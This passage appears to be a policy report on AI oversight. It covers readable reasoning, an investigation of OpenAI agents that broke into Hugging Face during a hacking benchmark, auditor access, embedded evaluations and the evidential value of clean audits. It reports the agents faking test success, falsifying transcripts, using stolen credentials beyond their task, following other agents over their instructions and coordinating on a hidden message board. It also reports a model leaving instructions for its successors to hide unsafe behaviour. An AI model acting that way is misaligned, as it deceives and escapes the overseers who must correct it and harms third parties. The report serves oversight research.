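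The burden depends on which systems the duty covers. It could require an agent that can delete data or move money to reason at length before such actions, but exempt a chatbot that suggests recipes. OpenAI's finding about smaller models also suggests that a developer can sometimes get more readable reasoning without losing performance by using a smaller model with more computing power. This may not work for the hardest tasks, where no smaller model can match the best one.

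### Defining compliance

The term "readable" is as vague as the AI Act's "sufficiently transparent". A regulator could require a minimum g-mean² score, but would have to choose the behaviours, the monitor, the length of the reasoning and whether to tell the model to evade the monitor, all of which change the score. A rule that a new model must not do worse than the previous one would be simpler, but it would favour a developer whose previous model's reasoning was already unreadable.

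Lawmakers could instead require developers to run specified tests before release, publish the results and let outsiders repeat them. This would have exposed Astra's decline even if OpenAI had preferred not to report it, and lawmakers would not have to set a threshold that nobody can yet justify. Outside testing of this kind has begun voluntarily. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will assess several claims about OpenAI's models under an agreement from November 2026, including whether the reasoning behind attempts to subvert safeguards would be detectable.

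### Models trained to look readable

Once a score has legal consequences, developers have a reason to train for it. They might produce models whose written reasoning is clear and looks harmless but has little connection to what the models do. The 2025 experiment shows how easily this could happen, because the model's reasoning looked better to the monitor while the model kept cheating.

Some training may avoid this problem. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning. It rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, which they measure by mutual information:

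information = uncertainty about the output before reading − uncertainty after reading

Suppose an agent deletes the backups in half of its runs. Before reading the agent's reasoning, an auditor has 1 bit of uncertainty about the action, the same as for a coin toss. If she can always predict the action with 95% confidence after reading it, about 0.29 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.71 bits of information. If the agent writes the same harmless-looking text whether or not it deletes the backups, the text provides no information about the action.

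Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to get past a monitor during training. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning matter more to the final answer.

This is a good reply to the claim that any training for readability must backfire. But the training rewards reasoning that predicts the output, even if it doesn't give the output's cause. An agent that had already decided to delete the backups could score well by announcing the deletion and inventing a respectable reason. A monitor could still stop it in time, but someone investigating its motive might believe the invented reason. A law based on this measure would therefore help more with prevention than with accountability.

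Free Press Journal reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits for their models, based partly on perplexity. Developers would not cross these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then have less to gain from making reasoning merely look readable, because doing so would not lower a model's capability score. They would still need to agree on how to tell whether the successor works.

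## What the reasoning records of the Hugging Face attack revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data sets. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read the agents' transcripts, including the chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from such records and how hard it is to learn from them.

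### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which it must use to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

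Some tasks were impossible because exploiting the weakness could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30% to 40%, while OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents used this system as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

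### What the investigators could read

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read all this in the time they had, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

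For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they took random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

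They learned from the fuller set, and only on the third visit, that agents had falsified some of their own records. They also discovered that a word they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. An auditor would benefit from running the same check when the developer has selected her transcripts, but she needs a second record to compare them with, such as the board used here.

### From an impossible task to a break-in

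The investigators' account suggests this chain of subgoals:

1. Pass the test by using the specified weakness.
2. If that is impossible, get the flag another way.
3. Make it look as if the flag came from the specified weakness.
4. Find out how the scorer, the program that marks the task, would check this.
5. Get into Hugging Face and look for clues about the scorer.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the later steps in the chain were based on a mistaken belief.

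The agents tried three ways of faking success: replacing the target program with one they could break into, altering their records, and interfering with the scoring. Knowing how the scorer worked would help with all three, and some agents hoped Hugging Face held data from earlier runs that would reveal this. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Early the next morning, it got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in.

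The chain is tidier than most individual agents' reasoning. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

### What the actions alone would have shown

A log of actions could have established most of what the agents did, but often not why.

| Step | What the actions show | What the reasoning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up on the intended solution | Agents turned to other methods | They had concluded that the specified weakness could not work |
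| Getting the flag | Agents calculated flags but kept working | They expected the scorer to reject those flags |
| Faking a genuine success | Agents built easier targets and tried to alter logs | They wanted to fool an automated scorer and seldom mentioned people |
| Studying the scorer | Agents left behind programs that reported on the scoring | Some knew that only other agents would benefit |
| Entering Hugging Face | Agents used other people's credentials and copied private data | They wanted clues about the scorer and knew they were exceeding their task |

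The second row is perhaps the most useful to an investigator. Without the reasoning, she would see that the agents attacked another company when they already had the answer. She might well conclude that they wanted access to the company's systems for its own sake.

The reasoning also changed the account of the agents' motive, pointing more often to the scorer than to solutions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data sets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI similarly said in August that they had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution or the records of other runs, so at least 86 wanted both. Sol judged the scorer to be the main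 motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other runs for about 30%.

OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete rather than wrong. The figures are rough, because the investigators had no time to check Sol's classifications in detail and because an agent might want another run's records for either purpose. The difference still matters for prevention, since removing published solutions from the internet would do little to stop an agent that already believes its task has no solution.

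The reasoning records also showed that some agents knew Hugging Face was not part of the test, which an action log would not have revealed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. These agents understood their instructions, so clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them.

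Some of the reasoning concerned actions the agents never took. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and asked the other agents to agree. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Sol found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human to what was happening. None did, in some cases because they saw no way to or thought it was not their task.

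The link between impossible tasks and the board has support that does not depend on the chains of thought. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Allowing for the number of tasks in each group, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the other 700:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

### How agents gave one another subgoals

The agent that started the board was stuck on an impossible task and asked for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first gave it all its notes. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the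 coordinator.

Some assignments required an agent to give up its chance to pass. An agent stops running once it submits its task, so it cannot watch the scoring. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that were near the end of their budgets. These volunteers would leave behind a program to report on the scoring after they stopped. Another experiment risked destroying the volunteer's target. One agent agreed, reasoning "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

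The attack on Hugging Face had no single planner. The agent that started the board noticed a restricted data set on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. Another agent found some and posted them, probably on the instructions of an agent called MARB051. The agent that found the credentials also extracted data from the server, and a different agent then repeated the method and shared it. MARB051 then left its earlier project and set up a place on the board to organise the work. An auditor who read only the first agent's transcript would have seen the request for credentials but had little reason to expect a break-in.

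Orders explain only part of what the agents did next. Of the 100 agents whose motives Sol classified, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have taken such requests as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI later reached a similar view of how the board came about. It had trained the models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to improvised channels. Serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run for the research model. The investigators could not check this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the origins of the behaviour in training.

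### Limits of the investigation

GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the transcripts was unreliable. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. Some answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For example, Sol found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%.

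Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second copy of Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. This fits AISI's finding that a monitor missed more violations when it could read the reasoning. Since Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no sign of this.

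They also could not run a counterfactual test on the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. One such test would be to tell the agents that no scorer reads their transcripts and see whether they still attack Hugging Face. The agents wrote that they wanted clues about the scorer, but without such a test it is unclear whether this caused the attack.

OpenAI ran a related experiment after the incident. In preliminary results, a model's rate of compromising systems outside its task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model had the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that the setup matters a great deal, but the experiment did not test the motive.

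Readers of the investigators' report see less of the evidence than the investigators did. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so the other examples are paraphrases. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. Every known case was a small and obvious test. The investigators found no sign that agents had tried to disguise their chains of thought, so an auditor can't assume that the record of actions is always the more trustworthy part of a transcript. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified actions in the transcripts unless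 those logs differ from what the investigators received.

### Why nobody acted in time

The transcripts explained the attack only afterwards. OpenAI's own report lists several earlier chances to notice what was happening.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
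| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the package system, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a rebuilt system |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. It claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating during the nearly 60 hours between the first known messages of the July run and the first disclosure of data by a Hugging Face server.

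But OpenAI makes this claim with hindsight, and the investigators did not test it. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to examine.

A good monitor alone would not have been enough, because staff found the message board in June, linked it to ExploitGym and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warning signs as well as to notice them. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was. It now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule addresses the June mistake more directly than better monitoring does, because it does not depend on someone recognising how serious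 the behaviour is.

### Comparison with the minimum disclosure record

The transcripts and the board together contained something for every field of the minimum disclosure record for subgoals.

| Field | What the records contained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | The instructions, including the rule to use only the specified weakness | Requests from other agents became additional tasks |
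| Options considered | Several plans, including some that agents rejected | Only options the agents wrote down |
| Selection criterion | Sometimes an explicit comparison, often just a hope of finding something useful | Nobody tested whether it determined the choice |
| Constraints checked | Statements that the attack was outside the task | Such statements rarely changed what agents did |
| Choice | A little over 90% of agents' activity on the board | Some recorded actions were false |
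| Delegation | Messages that investigators could nearly always trace to an author | The links were spread over tens of thousands of messages |
| Later revision | Agents' moves from one project to another | Some reconstructed times may be wrong by hours |

The records occasionally showed very clearly how an agent chose what to do. One agent considered an experiment that might have let it interfere with the scoring. It estimated that the experiment had a less than 5% chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20% chance of making it fail its own task, so it dropped the plan. Entries like this are very useful to an auditor, but few agents reasoned this precisely about Hugging Face.

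The main problem was finding these entries among so much text. A short record for each important step would have made that much easier, as long as the rule did not require too many. Agents addressed at least 24,778 messages to particular agents in about a week, so recording every piece of delegated work separately could have again produced too much text for anyone to read. It would have been more selective to require a record whenever an agent gained access that its task did not give it. The first such record could have appeared on 8 July, when agents reached the internet, three days before the break-in.

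The minimum record also lacks a field for what the agent believes about its situation. An entry such as "the scorer will read my transcript" would have shown anyone who knew the setup that the agents were mistaken. Correcting the mistake might have prevented the attack, although the agents could then have submitted their calculated flags and passed the test by cheating.

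## What auditors must be allowed to see

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets her see. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' reasoning but could not rerun the research model or study its training, so important questions remained open.

### Five levels of access

Each kind of access in the table lets an auditor investigate a safety question that she could not answer without it.

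| What the auditor can see | Question that requires it |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often does the model give harmful help when a user asks for it? |
| Raw reasoning | Did the agent recognise that it was exceeding its task? |
| Weights and activations | Does the model suspect a test when it never says so? |
| Training data, code and checkpoints | Did training reward the behaviour, and when did it start? |
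| Staff and internal records | When a monitor raises an alarm, does anyone stop the run? |

Raw reasoning is the model's own chain of thought, as opposed to a summary of it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training.

An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's outputs. She can count harmful answers but may not know how to interpret harmless ones. If a model fails a hacking test, it may be incapable of the task or it may be holding back. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the chain of thought can help her tell which.

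Developers can also share some of the numbers behind the text, which is one form of grey-box access. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An auditor who only reads outputs would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If she can look up the probability *p* that the model assigns to each token of that answer, she can calculate the chance directly:

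chance of the answer = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

This covers only the exact wording she thought to check.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect or alter a model's weights and activations. She needs it to look for a suspicion that doesn't appear in the model's written output, although the tools for doing so are still unreliable. It also lets her retrain the model. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help build weapons, the auditor has to try to train the refusals away to learn how well they would hold up against a thief with a copy of the weights.

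Some faults appear during training and may be hard to find afterwards. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An auditor who received only the finished model might never have found these instructions.

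An auditor who only tests a model cannot learn how the company will respond to a warning. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board and let the run continue. To learn why, an auditor would have to talk to the staff or read their records.

The case against output-only audits goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They argued that deeper access can reveal dangerous abilities and weaknesses that an auditor would otherwise miss, and that auditors also need technical information about how the developer built and tested the model. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which turns this argument into a scheme that companies and regulators can use.

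### What counts as appropriate access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The standard may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not define how much access each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe correspond to these terms.

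| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

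On this reading, a company could call its access "best practice" while letting evaluators see little more than outputs. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time, but the current wording puts little pressure on companies to share more.

An evaluator with excellent access may still have too few days to use it. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluations last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design their own tests, fix mistakes and rerun the tests.

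Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. Whether a company can keep such a model under control depends on the company as well as the model.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, lists what each company supplied. METR got access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also got non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

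METR assessed whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

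Testing a released model could not have supported this conclusion, because an agent's opportunities depend on how closely the company watches it. METR therefore needed the internal information, which came from the companies it was assessing.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. OpenAI gave outside testers less control in 2025. It said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it covered their findings in its own system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, "where possible and relevant".

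METR acknowledges that a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and left. Publishing the list of participants at the start would solve this, although some companies might then decline to join.

METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It acknowledges that it made such decisions partly because it needed good relations with the companies. The report is good evidence that the risk existed somewhere in the industry, but a regulator could not use it to decide which company to inspect first.

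### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with an employee's access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the usual practice of testing only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, a company may have used a dangerous model internally for a long time. The risk can also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a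 model that OpenAI did not plan to release, which supports Apollo's argument.

METR published its own proposal in October. According to the magazine Mother Jones, METR wanted evaluators who experiment on unreleased models to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. That access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Evaluators could then set up their own experiments instead of relying on the company's existing results.

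It is unclear how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge. METR's May report draws on an earlier embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, initiated by an employee there, in which people tried to defeat the company's safeguards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, a second essay by Amodei described further steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The best-documented arrangements since the pledges are OpenAI's.

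### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

The terms differ among the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest accounts of their organizations' conditions. The table compares these two agreements, with some details from OpenAI's announcement and press reports.

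| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Materials | Code, data, checkpoints, and training results with reasoning and rewards | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
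| Staff | Employees chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers who can provide context |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two public reports | A public report without results on internal-only models |

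METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, read training records and set its own priorities within that run. In a footnote that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI concedes that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

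Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will analyse models during training to find faults and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings. This is closer to consultancy than to an audit. Outsiders therefore have less reason to treat the results as an independent assessment, though the work is no less useful to OpenAI.

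If Transluce found a serious fault in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would prevent it from telling the public. The complete findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would know.

Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but readers may learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

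### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

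OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz notes that the apparent grounds for the dismissals involved sharing information with an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

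OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describes the access as deep and says it covers the tools and models most important for testing key safety claims. OpenAI adds that the programme supports its White House Accord commitments, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

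The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the question most likely to require Slack messages and candid interviews. OpenAI can fairly cite missing standards as a reason to start small, but it shouldn't describe the result as what Altman promised.

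Even so, the agreements provide evidence that the Hugging Face investigators did not have. Apollo is supposed to receive training results with the rewards the model earned, and could use them to check whether training encouraged a behaviour.

By December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much of this Apollo would get. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports. An OpenAI employee argued that the part Meinke described was the complete training run of a frontier model, according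 to the Arabic-language news site El Badil.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A complete training run would provide substantial evidence about what the training rewarded, but it would not show how OpenAI's staff use the model or whether it misbehaves when they do. Apollo had announced that it would also investigate internal use. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain its limits publicly, so readers can at least follow the dispute, which they could not have done under METR's silent-exit rule.

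### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published twelve days after the pledges, asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The CHIVE experiments support the warning in its title. Tools for reading activations did not help even strong AI investigators in those experiments, so an auditor could receive full white-box access and still learn little. Auditors also need a clear question, a suitable method, enough time and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

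With a clear question, an auditor knows which records matter. But if the developer sets the question too narrowly, she may never see the problem. The same can happen if the developer selects the records, as OpenAI at first did for the Hugging Face investigators. METR's new agreement is a reasonable compromise because OpenAI chose the training run and METR chooses what to look for in it.

For a counterfactual test, an auditor has to run the model again, so a copy of the records is not enough. If she uses AI to read the records, as the Hugging Face investigators did, she has to check its work. Suppose the AI classifies 1,000 transcripts, and she rereads 50 at random and finds that it misclassified five. Her best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. She would have to reread many more transcripts to narrow that range.

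That kind of checking takes time. The three Hugging Face investigators had a combined 18 working days at OpenAI, while Apollo's six people would have a combined total of about 500 over four months. The extra time could matter more than access to another category of document.

Independence is harder to measure. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, supplies the devices it works on and must approve its embedded staff. Requiring approval is a sensible way to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a developer could also use it to keep out a tough critic. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help when an auditor hopes for a job at the company she is assessing, but not when an organisation needs the company's permission for its next assessment.

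An independent auditor must also be able to refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past work, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Such a refusal is more informative than a weak assessment that readers might mistake for approval.

Access is still just as important, because even a highly skilled auditor can't reliably work out from a finished model's answers what its training rewarded. The slogan is best read as a warning that giving an auditor access does not by itself establish anything about the system.

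### Trade secrets and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use token probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR, for example, has seen non-public information from four competitors.

Some audits require dangerous material. To measure what a model can do, an auditor may need a version that does not refuse requests, and that version could help someone plan a cyberattack. An auditor who finds ways around a model's safeguards also has information that an attacker would want.

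Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably control these risks with measures that other industries already use. An auditor can analyse a model's internals through an interface without getting access to the weights. She can read sensitive documents in a secure room, on an account that expires when the work ends. Companies can screen auditors and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Secure enclaves could let an auditor run tests without exposing sensitive information, but they are less practical for now because every party must be online at the same time and large computations are still inefficient.

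Such measures address some objections better than others. Having auditors work on site greatly reduces the risk that model weights will leak, so security is a weak reason to keep an auditor from reading incident reports there. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a new training method, because she could remember the idea without copying anything. But she often needs only the part that bears on her question, such as what the developer rewarded.

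Logging which files an auditor opens is a common safeguard, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it, but it can also weaken the audit. A developer who reads the logs can learn what the auditor suspects and prepare for it. The European Commission can have such logging switched off during its own inspections. In a voluntary audit, a third party could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

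An auditor working on-site can still disagree with the company about what the auditor may publish. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will have the unredacted findings, so it can judge whether a deletion protects a secret or only spares the company embarrassment. Its members are independent of OpenAI's management but sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so outsiders may not accept them as neutral.

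EU data protection law offers a better approach, because an authority or a court settles disputes over trade secrets. A reviewer with the same role in AI audits could replace secret details with a summary. For example, the reviewer could report that a monitor missed more than half of the attacks in a test, without revealing how the attacks worked. The reviewer would need technical expertise and a short deadline, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has released the model.

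## From finding no fault to showing that a system is safe

An auditor may get every kind of access she asks for and find nothing wrong. How strongly this suggests that the system is safe depends mainly on how likely she was to find a fault if there was one. Under the coverage premise, her result is good evidence of safety, but nobody knows that likelihood well for current AI systems.

### Why one fault outweighs many clean tests

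An auditor can verify only a specific claim. The claim "This agent never deletes files outside its own folder" covers every run, including future ones. One such deletion refutes it, however many clean runs came before, while a clean run makes it only somewhat more probable. If the claim is instead that the agent deletes such files in fewer than one run in 1,000, a single deletion doesn't refute it, and the auditor has to count how many runs include one.

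Developers' claims can be weaker than they sound. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. An auditor can check the scores, but a better score does not guarantee that the model will do less harm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. The developer would then have to word its claims so that someone could prove them wrong.

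### How much a clean audit lowers the risk

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit never flags a harmless model. Of 1,000 such models, on average 100 have a hidden objective. An audit that catches 35.5% of those misses 64.5 on average, and it also passes the 900 harmless models. The chance that a model with a clean audit has a hidden objective is therefore 64.5 / 964.5, or about 6.7%. If the audit catches 58%, the chance is 42 / 942, or about 4.5%.

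For a starting chance *p* and a detection rate *d*, the formula is:

chance after a clean audit = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Share of hidden objectives the audit catches | Chance left if it started at 10% | Chance left if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% | 6.7% | 39% |
| 58% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 91% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The first two detection rates are illustrative figures from Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench, where the investigating agent knew that someone had planted a behaviour and had ten guesses at what it was. A real auditor has neither advantage. The starting chance is invented, and two people who disagree about it will still disagree after the audit. False alarms would weaken the result further. If the audit flagged 20% of harmless models, a clean result at the 58% detection rate would leave a 5.5% chance instead of 4.5%.

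A second audit with the same tools will tend to miss the same faults as the first. If two audits were independent and each caught 58% of hidden objectives, two clean results would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.9%. But if a method always catches one half of all hidden objectives and never catches the other half, the first clean audit lowers the chance from 10% to 5.3%, and further audits with that method don't lower it at all.

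AuditBench has a milder version of this problem. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Its overall average was 58%, so its success rate on models that had learned from demonstrations must have been about 31%. At that rate, a clean audit leaves a 7.1% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor of a real model does not know which group the model resembles.

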